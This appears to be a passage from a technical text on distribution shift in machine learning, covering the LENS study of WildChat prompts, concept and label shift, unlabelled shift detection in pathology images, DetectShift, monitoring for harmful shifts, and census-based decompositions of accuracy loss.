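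Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used these logs to test how well a model trained on some people's prompts serves others. They call their procedure LENS. From 479,000 English conversations they kept the first prompt and the first reply, and they split these pairs in three ways:

- By time. They sorted the pairs by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. To test on month N, they trained one model on 10,000 pairs from months up to an earlier month M, and an "oracle" model on 10,000 pairs from months up to N.
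- By user group. They treated each internet address as a user and divided users into thirds by when they first appeared and by how many prompts they sent per day. Eight of the nine combinations had enough data. One model learned from a different group than the test group, and the oracle learned from the test group.
- By place. They did the same with nine cities and regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, using 5,000 training pairs for each.

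This gave 192 combinations of training and test data. They fine-tuned three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) to imitate the recorded replies. In each combination, the model and its oracle answered the same 100 test prompts, none of which were in the oracle's training set, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

To measure the shift, they compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure, MAUVE, groups the prompts by the model's internal representation of them and compares how common each group is in the two samples. It is near 1 when the samples are alike and near 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The Δ-score is the probability that a test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many word sequences the samples share.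 As a baseline, they also compared 72 pairs of random samples. The results are averages over the three models:

| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | | | |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

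Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". This figure is the average share of comparisons that the model lost to its oracle, not a 73% fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. In the comparisons over time, the older model lost 54% of those, a modest disadvantage that was larger for longer gaps. For example, the smaller Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of all comparisons in month 7 and won 30%.

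### How well the measures predicted the loss

In the time split, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap grew. In the comparison of places, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54 and an unusually low loss rate of 77%. Seegmiller and Preum call this relationship a correlation but give no coefficient.

Across the three splits, the measures do not predict the loss. The shift between user groups is milder than the shift over time on all three measures in the table, yet the loss rate between user groups is twice as high. A company that measured a MAUVE of 0.6 on its own prompts could not tell from this study how large a loss to expect.

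Part of the discrepancy comes from the oracles. When the test month is 7, the oracle's training data come from months 0 to 7, so only an eighth of them are from month 7, and half are from months 0 to 3, the same period as the older model's data. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's data come from the test group. Near-copies may also have helped the oracle, because heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, and one person's prompts could end up in both the oracle's training set and the test set.

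Even so, a 1% win rate is surprisingly low for two models that differ only in a few thousand training examples. A useful control would compare two models trained on separate random samples of the same prompts, but the paper reports no such test.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of early and late prompts and found the later ones longer, with more explicit instructions about format. They suggest that users' expectations changed as they became familiar with the models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of prompts to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, instead attributes most of the change to new users who differed from the earlier ones. In that case, much of the temporal shift is a subpopulation shift, and knowing which users are new would help to correct it.

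### When the right answer changes too

Seegmiller and Preum classify the change in prompts as covariate shift. This holds for prompts whose right answers stay the same, such as a request to use the word "impartial" in a sentence or to explain how cells copy chemical marks on DNA. Other prompts have answers that depend on something outside the text:

- On the date, as in "Who is the world chess champion?"
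- On the place, as in "What is the minimum wage?"
- On the user, as in a request for a CV covering "my" last three years of work.

For these prompts, P(Y|X) can change while the wording stays the same, so the shift is also a concept shift. *SituatedQA* (2021) is a collection of such questions that draws on existing question sets. Date-dependent questions are abundant in those sets because annotators wrote down the answer that was current at the time. Place-dependent questions are rarer because annotators could not agree on which place was meant and often rejected them. The same thing happens in classification. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild-Time* that "neural network attack" was at first a popular keyword in computer security and later became more common in machine learning, so the most likely field of a paper with those words in its title changed.

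As with English skills in Puerto Rico, recording the missing variable can turn concept shift into covariate shift. But the date is awkward to add because next month's date never occurs in the training data, so source and target don't overlap. The date is most useful when the pattern recurs. Webb, Lee and colleagues compared satellite images of French farmland from May and November 2013. The recorded land use was the same in both months, but P(Y|X) had changed considerably, since a wheat field is green in May and bare in November. A model given the month can use what it learned from the previous November's images.

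The replies in the logs also changed, which matters because the LENS models learned to imitate them. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 24% of conversations overall, but in none from July to October 2023, when Zhao and colleagues suspended it to save money, and in more than half from January 2024 onward. They also found that the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023. The same prompt could therefore have a different recorded reply in May 2023 than in February 2024.

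Some of the oracle's advantage over time may therefore come from imitating better replies. To isolate the effect of the prompts, one could have a single model answer all 479,000 prompts and train on those answers. The problem is larger in newer data. *Worth the Wait* (2026) describes the biggest release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025 and includes replies from six OpenAI models.

### A rising class frequency that looks like covariate shift

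Suppose a company sorts incoming prompts into coding requests and others, using only whether the prompt contains the word "error". The word occurs in 60% of coding requests and 5% of other prompts, and these rates stay the same. The share of coding requests rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three months, so this is a pure label shift:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 10% | 20% | 30% |
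| Prompts with "error" | 10.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| P(coding given "error") | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| P(coding given no "error") | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Estimated coding requests, assuming covariate shift | 10% | 13% | 16% |

As in the clinic's outbreak, someone who looks only at the inputs sees only the second row and can mistake it for covariate shift. They would then estimate that coding requests make up 16% of prompts in month 3, about half the true share, and neither MAUVE nor a general test for change in the inputs would reveal the error.

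Labels from month 2 would reveal it, even if they arrived a month late. Of 1,000 prompts that month, about 160 contain "error", and 75% of these are coding requests, more than four standard errors above the expected 57%.

### Late labels and small steps

Labels for past data often arrive after a delay. One Wild-Time task, for example, is to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 15 days, and after 15 days the answer is known. The hospital can then correct for concept shift.

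Suppose the clinic's laboratory needs three weeks to confirm a diagnosis, the clinic sees 25 patients with fever a week, and P(ill|fever) is near one half and rising by 2 percentage points a week. The clinic estimates the current probability by averaging the most recent confirmed diagnoses:

| Weeks of diagnoses used | Points behind the true value | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
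|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 13 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

A shorter window makes the estimate more current but noisier. The clinic could also extend the trend forward, which would remove the lag if the rise continued at the same rate. After a sudden change, no window helps for the first three weeks, because no diagnoses from after the change have been confirmed yet.

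Small steps are also easier to follow under covariate shift, because the inputs from consecutive months overlap. Suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its average rises by 0.3 a month. With importance weights, 1,000 labelled examples from last month are equivalent to about 914 unweighted examples from this month. The same number from three months ago are equivalent to about 445, and from ten months ago to less than one. If the average instead jumped by 3 in a single month, last month's 1,000 examples would also be equivalent to less than one.

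Yao and colleagues compared ERM with fine-tuning a model on each period in chronological order. On titles of scientific preprints, where the change is gradual, accuracy on later dates was 50.3% with fine-tuning and 45.9% with ERM. On satellite images, ERM did better, with 54.1% accuracy against 44.3%. Neither method used labels from the test period, so the comparison tests whether recent data deserve more weight, not how well a model can follow a shift as new labels arrive.

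### Testing by date

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets hides temporal shift, because both sets then contain the same mixture of dates. Suppose the health authority widens its definition of the disease halfway through the year, so that P(ill|fever) rises from 1/3 to 0.60. In a random split of the whole year, 47% of patients with fever are ill, so the best rule classifies them all as not ill and is wrong about 47% of them in the test set. In the following months, it will be wrong about 60% of patients with fever. A clinic that trains on the first half of the year and tests on the second would measure the 60% error rate.

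Yao and colleagues therefore split each data set at a date. They also held out some examples from the training period, which shows what a random split would have reported:

| Task | Held-out data from the training period | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Field of scientific preprints | 53.8% | 45.9% |
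| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |

For systems that developers update often, they suggest a second test that retrains the model at each date and measures its accuracy over the next few.

A lower score on later data could also mean that the later examples are harder. To check, Koh and colleagues trained one model on Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2019, and tested both on the later years. The older model was worse by at most 3.1%. The drop in score can be small even over several years, as with the census predictions in New York between 2010 and 2017. It also doesn't always grow with time. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

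## Detecting a shift: tumour images from other hospitals

Testing by date needs labels from the later period, which are often unavailable for a predictor in use. A hospital that runs a tumour classifier gets new tissue images every day, but having a pathologist label each one is slow and expensive. The hospital can still check, without labels, whether the new images differ from the old ones. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied whether such a difference means that the classifier performs worse.

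Their classifier was PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with captions. It compares an image with one sentence that describes tumour tissue and one that describes normal tissue, and turns the two similarities into probabilities. Guan and Zhou left the model unchanged and applied it to the tissue slides in the WILDS collection, which come from five hospitals:

| Sites | Role | Scanner | Images | Share with tumour |
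|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Reference | Pannoramic | 33,560 | 50% |
| 4 | New site | Hamamatsu | 34,904 | 50% |
| 5 | New site | Philips | 85,054 | 50% |

The model had not trained on any of these slides. Data from the reference sites replace the source data, because a hospital that buys a classifier rarely gets the training data.

Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site and compared each batch with the whole reference set on four measures of shift. They divided each score by the average score of 20 batches drawn from the reference set, so a value of 1 means a batch differs from the reference set only as much as the set's own batches do on average. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a random normal one.

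| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | about 25 | about 25 |
| Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Classifier that tells the new site from the reference | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in the AUC for tumours | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

All four measures detected a shift at both sites, but performance dropped only at site 4. The other site had the larger Mahalanobis distance. Label shift cannot explain the drop, because half of the images at every site show tumours.

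The 40 batches come from only two hospitals, so they amount to little more than two observations. Twenty batches of 5,000 from site 4 use each of its images about three times on average, so the batches agree partly because they share images. The study therefore shows that a large shift can be harmless, but not how often this happens. The ratios for the first two measures also depend on batch size. Their baseline is sampling noise, which shrinks as batches grow, so larger batches would have given ratios above 25 for the same two hospitals.

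### How the tests work

A two-sample test assumes that two samples come from the same distribution and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, the test raises an alarm. At the clinic, 270 of 1,000 old patients had fever. If 8 of the next 20 have it, the p-value is about 0.2, and there is no alarm. If 41 of the next 100 have it, the p-value is about 0.003, and the test raises an alarm.

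For a measurement such as temperature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each value in the old sample with the share in the new one, and takes the largest gap. For categories such as predicted classes, the chi-squared test compares the counts.

Comparing many measurements at once requires a different method, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD uses a kernel to measure how similar examples are. It adds the average similarity within the source to the average similarity within the target, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. To get a p-value, one repeatedly shuffles which examples count as source and which as target, recalculates the MMD each time, and finds how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

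Another option is to test each measurement separately. With 32 independent measurements, each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.0016, which keeps that chance at 5% or less even if the measurements are not independent.

A domain classifier learns to tell source from target on half of the data, then predicts the origin of each example in the other half. If the distributions are the same, it should be right about half the time. With 100 held-out examples, it has to get at least 61 right to signal a shift at the 0.05 level. With 10,000, about 51% accuracy is enough.

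### Which tests found which shifts

Raw images have thousands of pixels, and the power of these tests, their chance of detecting a real shift, tends to fall as the number of inputs grows. One can first reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to do this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by removing images of one class, and by adversarial changes (small changes computed to fool a classifier). Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in question. The table gives the share of all these shifts that each method detected, by the number of target images:

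| What the test compared | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one by one | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels together, by MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | |
| Output of an untrained network, by MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | |
| Label classifier's probabilities, one by one | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Label classifier's predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

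The best method overall used the class probabilities from an ordinary ten-class classifier, as in the label shift test of Lipton and colleagues. Ten probabilities need only a mild Bonferroni correction, and they keep more information than the predicted class. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, presumably because it can train on only half of them.

The averages hide large differences between shifts. These are the rates for the best method:

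| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and enlargement | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only one class left, some images altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing images of one class causes a pure label shift, which can be very small. For example, removing a tenth of the images of the digit zero lowers their share from 10% to 9.1%, a change too small to detect with 100 images. If a test detects no shift, the sample may therefore just have been too small.

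These results come from older networks and simulated shifts, so the percentages are not a guide to today's systems. The ranking of the methods is more useful because it shows that a classifier already in use can also detect shifts with almost no extra work.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from any of these tests means that P(X) has changed. It does not identify the kind of shift, because covariate, label and concept shift can all change the inputs. The clinic's rise in fever could come from any of the three. Testing the model's predictions instead does not help, because they depend only on the inputs. Lipton and colleagues note that their test sometimes detects covariate and concept shift as well as label shift, but it can detect concept shift only when the inputs change too.

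A pure concept shift, such as the wider definition of the disease, raises no alarm. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which even the overall distribution of labels stays the same. Two inputs X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution, and the label changes from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂², plus noise in both cases. Swapping the inputs turns one formula into the other, so P(Y) stays the same. P(X) also stays the same, but P(Y|X) changes. With 50,000 samples from each side, tests on the inputs, the labels and the predictions detected no shift. The paper's method, which compares how much each input contributes to the predictions, detected the change, but only by comparing the old model with a second one trained on the new labels.

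Testing inputs one by one can also miss a change in the correlation between them. Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either. The separate tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, again with 50,000 samples. Comparing the correlations directly would have shown a gap of more than 30 standard errors, but one has to think of making that comparison.

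### Testing for each kind with target labels

With some labels from the target, the kinds can be separated. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure each change by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the target of the logarithm of the ratio of target to source probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The divergences of the factors add up to that of the joint distribution in two ways:

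KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

For the clinic's three original shifts, the values are:

| What changed | Covariate shift (nurse) | Label shift (outbreak) | Concept shift (wider definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.119 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Y given X | 0 | 0.108 | 0.040 |
| Y | 0.025 | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| X given Y | 0.094 | 0 | 0.016 |
| X and Y together | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.040 |

Checking which divergences are zero identifies the shift. The divergence for Y given X is zero under covariate shift, and the divergence for X given Y is zero under label shift. Neither is zero under the concept shift.

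In practice, the divergences have to come from samples. The procedure, called DetectShift, works as follows:

1. Mix labelled source and target examples, and train three classifiers to guess an example's origin, one from the input, one from the label and one from both. (If the label has few classes, counting them is enough.)
2. Turn each classifier's probabilities into ratios of target to source probability, with the formula used for importance weights.
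3. Average the logarithm of the ratio over held-out target examples. This estimates KL(X), KL(Y) and KL(X,Y).
4. Subtract to get the other two, for example KL(Y|X) = KL(X,Y) − KL(X).

Divergences estimated from samples are never exactly zero, so each needs a test. For X, Y and the two together, DetectShift shuffles the origins of the held-out examples and recalculates the divergence. For X given Y, it shuffles them only within each class, which keeps the class frequencies the same. These tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. For X given Y, this assumes that the label has a limited number of classes.

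A shift in Y given X is harder to test for, because an input such as a photograph rarely occurs twice, so there are no labels to shuffle among identical inputs. DetectShift instead replaces the target labels with random draws from a model of P(Y|X). If that model is poor, the test can raise too many false alarms. Someone who runs all five tests should also lower the level of each from 5% to 1%, to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

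Maia Polo and colleagues changed the class frequencies in two image collections and a set of product reviews without changing the examples within each class. DetectShift correctly found no change in X given Y and detected the other kinds of change, except when the shifts were smallest. In another test, the source was MNIST and the target mixed in up to 50% USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The tests found a change in X but not in Y given X, so the team reweighted the source for covariate shift, which made a simple classifier more accurate. Each comparison had only about 310 held-out images, so on its own, the failure to detect a change in Y given X is weak evidence that there was none. The result is believable mainly because a clear digit has the same label in both collections.

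Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to credit records of Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label is whether a person will fall behind on a debt within three months. The divergence for the inputs grew from the start. From February 2020, the gap between the total divergence and the input divergence widened, which means that P(Y|X) was changing more. They suggest that banks' relief measures in the pandemic, such as longer payment terms, caused this, but they did not test it.

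### Detected is not the same as harmful

The size of a divergence is a poor guide to harm. In the clinic's table, the concept shift has the smallest total, 0.040, yet it changes which rule is best, while the covariate shift has a total of 0.119 and requires no new rule. (Dividing a known loss of accuracy among the kinds of shift takes a different calculation.)

A small p-value is an even poorer guide, because it also depends on the sample size. Suppose the share of patients with fever rises from 27% to 27.5% and P(Y|X) stays the same. The error rate of always predicting "everyone is well" rises from 10.0% to 10.2%. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the difference in fever is 0.25 standard errors. With 100,000 in each, it is 2.5 standard errors, and the test detects the shift.

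Rabanser and colleagues found such a case by accident. Their tests detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which everyone had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the shift does not hurt accuracy. Accuracy also did not fall when they trained a network on objects photographed from one half of a circle and tested it on views from the other half, although their tests clearly distinguished the two sets.

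One way to check whether a shift is harmful is to label the target images that a domain classifier rates most likely to come from the target, and measure the model's accuracy on those. This takes far fewer labels than a full check, but because these are the least familiar images, it probably makes the shift look worse than it is.

Guan and Zhou propose a signal that needs no labels, the model's average confidence, measured by how far its tumour probabilities lie from 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at site 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at site 5, in line with performance. Two sites cannot establish that this works in general, but there is a broader test of a similar signal. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared detectors on 14 shifts, using pretrained networks for tables such as TabPFN. They counted seven shifts as harmful because accuracy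 fell by more than 4.8 points. Averaged over each group of seven, the detectors raised an alarm this often on batches of 128 examples:

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
| Their own method, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| Their own method, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

MMD raised an alarm almost regardless of whether the shift was harmful, including on every batch of a data set where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. The confidence signal was more selective, but it still gave a false warning for more than half of the harmless batches. The method of Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrains the network's last layers to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying right on labelled examples. This is easier if the new batch differs from those examples. The method's lead may be overstated, because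 they chose its learning rate using data known to be shifted.

They also prove that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. Accuracy falls only if more of the target data lies where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor reacts to any change in where the data lies. It also cannot detect concept shift.

A few labels allow a direct test for harm. The method introduced by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a chosen tolerance, say 5 points. The bounds hold simultaneously over time, so one can check every day without accumulating false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by having a second model label the remaining cases. Suppose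 the error on 10,000 unlabelled cases is 8% when measured against the second model's labels. On 200 cases with true labels, the error is 14% measured against the true labels and 9% measured against the second model's. The estimate is then 8 + (14 − 9), or 13%. It is right on average however bad the second model is, and if that model is good, it is less noisy than an estimate from the 200 true labels alone.

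The average error since deployment is slow to reflect a sudden change. If a classifier's error is 10% for ten months and then jumps to 30%, the average passes 15% only in the fourth month after the jump, even when every case has a true label.

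## Dividing a loss of accuracy among kinds of shift: employment in two US states

With some target labels, one can measure how much accuracy a predictor has lost, but choosing a repair also requires knowing what caused the loss. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky consider a model that uses census records to predict whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia, and its accuracy is 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They assume enough labels from Maryland to measure accuracy but too few to train a new model. One could reweight the West Virginian records, add a variable to them, or pay for a survey in Maryland. The best choice depends on how much of the nine-point loss comes from the change in P(X) and how much from the change in P(Y|X).

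### Comparing people found in both states

Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss on people with record x in the source, and r_Q(x) its average loss on such people in the target. A change in P(Y|X) can open a gap between the two, but the gap is measurable only for records that occur in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution of inputs,

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

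where p and q are the probabilities of x in source and target. If a record is much rarer in one state than in the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller probability. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula | When it is large | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mix | Average of r_P under s, minus its average under p | Maryland has more of the people the model already got wrong in West Virginia | Reweight the source data |
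| Changed relation | Average of r_Q − r_P under s | The same kind of person has a different chance of a job | Add variables, or collect enough target labels to retrain |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Average of r_Q under q, minus its average under s | Maryland has people who were rare or absent in West Virginia | Label more people of this kind |

The changed relation is the share of Y|X, and the other two terms together are the share of X.

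Nobody can draw a sample from s, so Cai and colleagues reweight the two samples they have. They get the weights from a classifier that tells the states apart, as Liu and colleagues did when they searched for the people whose incomes differ most between California and Puerto Rico. These weights never exceed 1, whereas importance weights have no upper limit.

### One loss, several ways to split it

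Suppose 80% of the people in the source are young and 20% are older, and in the target 20% are young and 80% are older. The model's error rate for young people is 10% in both places, but its error rate for older people is 30% in the source and 50% in the target. Its overall error rate is therefore 14% in the source and 42% in the target, a rise of 28 points.

A simple way to split the 28 points is to change one factor at a time. If the ages change first, the error rises from 14% to 26%, and the new relation between input and label then raises it to 42%. If the relation changes first, the error rises from 14% to 18%, and the change in ages then raises it to 42%. In the shared distribution each group makes up half, so the error is 20% with the source's relation and 30% with the target's.

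| Convention | Share of X | Share of Y given X |
|---|---|---|
| X changes first | 12 points | 16 points |
| Y given X changes first | 24 points | 4 points |
| Shared distribution | 18 points | 10 points |

All three are arithmetically correct. The new age mix alone would lower accuracy by 12 points and the new relation alone by 4. The remaining 12 points are lost only because both changed, since older people became harder to predict and there are more of them. The data don't determine how to divide those 12 points between the two changes, so the split depends on a convention.

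The shared distribution divides them evenly here only because the example is symmetric. If older people made up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, with the same error rates as before, the loss would be 18 points. Y|X would account for 10 of those points if X changed first, 2 if Y|X changed first, and 4.1 with the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues also consider other shared distributions, including one proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which would assign 3.3 points to Y|X. Another drops every record whose probabilities in the two places differ by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of three, it would drop older people and assign none of the loss to Y|X.

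Cai and colleagues report that in practice their qualitative conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice. Still, figures depend on the convention, including the 89% that this method attributed to Y|X between California and Puerto Rico, and other work uses different conventions. Singh and colleagues change X first in their tests for harmed subgroups. Tigre and Souto (2026) change the relation first in the informal version in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* and use the shared distribution in the formal one.

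Tigre and Souto apply the split to consumer surveys in which a language model simulates the customers. If the simulated panel contains too many young urban shoppers, a company can reweight it, as long as it includes enough shoppers of other kinds. If the model overstates how much young urban shoppers want to buy, reweighting can't correct the error, and only answers from real customers can.

### Three census experiments

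Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had built themselves, so they knew what it ought to find. The terms are in percentage points of accuracy:

| | Education left out, West Virginia to Maryland | Trained only on people up to 25 | Trained on too many people up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mix | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Changed relation | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 1.4 | 17.2 | 5.2 |
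| Accuracy in the target | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| Remedy | Add education | Train on more people of all ages | Reweight by age |
| Accuracy after the remedy | 70% | 73% | 80% |

In the West Virginia example, the researchers deliberately removed education from the records. Marylanders are more educated on average, and education affects employment, so removing it creates a concept shift, just as the unrecorded job sector did in the income example. This shift accounts for about three quarters of the loss, with a standard error of about one point. When the researchers put education back and retrained on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training labels from Maryland. An analyst who didn't know education had been removed would have had to guess which variable was missing.

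In the other two experiments, the target is the general population. Most people up to 25 are still in school, so their employment is easy to predict, but a model trained only on them does badly on older people. The method correctly attributes almost all of this loss of accuracy to the shift in X.

In the experiment with too many young people, the term for unfamiliar inputs is the larger of the two X terms. The usual remedy for unfamiliar inputs is new data, yet reweighting the existing data worked very well. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the term for a harder mix was larger than in the experiment with young people only. They also warn that the division between the two X terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so counting the older people in the source seems a safer way to choose between reweighting and new data.

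### Satellite images: the loss moves to another term

The decomposition also works with features of the input instead of the input itself. Cai and colleagues used this to examine a domain adaptation method, which uses unlabelled target data to prepare a model for the target. The task was to classify land or building use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also have different mixes of regions.

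The method, called a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a network to predict the label on source images while making its internal features hard to classify as source or target. Its accuracy on the target was no better than ERM's. Cai and colleagues decomposed each network's loss of accuracy using the features from its second-to-last layer:

| | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix of features | 2.8 | 0.3 |
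| Changed relation between features and label | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the two terms for the features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as it was designed to do, but the loss reappeared in the relation between features and label. Both networks received the same images, so this shift came from the features DANN learned rather than from a change in the world. Those features are distributed similarly in both periods but relate differently to the label, a drawback of mapping inputs to similar features that Ben-David pointed out.

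### Why one cause changes several factors

The census experiments each have one dominant term because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Outside such experiments, one cause can change several factors at once. For example, a new hospital has different patients, cameras and diagnostic habits.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, call such shifts compound. Their example is a new imaging device, which produces different images. If the device is more available to some groups of patients than to others, it also changes which patients are photographed, and so how ill the photographed patients are.

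The main case is a network that sorts photographs of skin into 26 common conditions and a class for everything else. It was trained on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the network's three best guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American test data and 12.86 in the Colombian data.

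To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a simple causal graph in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested each part for a change that the parts before it could not explain:

- Age and sex have no causes in the graph, so a direct comparison was enough. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40, while the share of women was similar.
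- For the conditions, they weighted the cases so that age and sex matched in both countries. Three of the 27 classes still differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for instance, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data.
- For the photographs, they matched age, sex and condition, and the network's outputs still differed. One visible difference was that older women with the same diagnosis had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US, though this rests on only 18 and 61 cases.

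The population, its class frequencies, and the images of a given condition had all changed, so neither the covariate shift correction nor the label shift correction fits this case.

The second case is a model that uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac and coronary units, who differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. The researchers suspect that one unrecorded variable, the reason for admission, influences everything else in the record.

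They also tried a fix that used only source data, adjusting the predictions so that error rates were equal across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap between those groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but the gap grew to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

With 18 or 55 cases in a subgroup, their tests can easily miss a real change, and Schrouff and colleagues advise reading the results as a list of possible problems rather than as proof that the remaining parts are stable.

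### Attribution to causal mechanisms

With a causal graph, one can divide the loss among the graph's parts instead of between X and Y|X. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) factor the joint distribution into causal mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. They then attribute the change in the data to the mechanisms that changed.

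Their measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not depend on the predictor. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the change in the predictor's loss. It estimates the loss for every combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting source data, then averages each mechanism's effect over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among players. The shares always add up to the whole change in loss, and a mechanism that did not change gets zero. In the symmetric example of young and older people, this method gives 18 points to X and 10 to Y|X, the same split as the shared distribution gives.

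A regression problem of theirs shows the difference that the predictor makes. Let Y be θX plus noise with standard deviation 1. Between source and target, θ goes from 1 to 2 and the average of X from 0 to 1, while the standard deviation of X stays at 1. These are the resulting attributions:

| | X | Y given X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, whatever the model | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
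| Squared error of the model that predicts X | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Squared error of the model that predicts 2X | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

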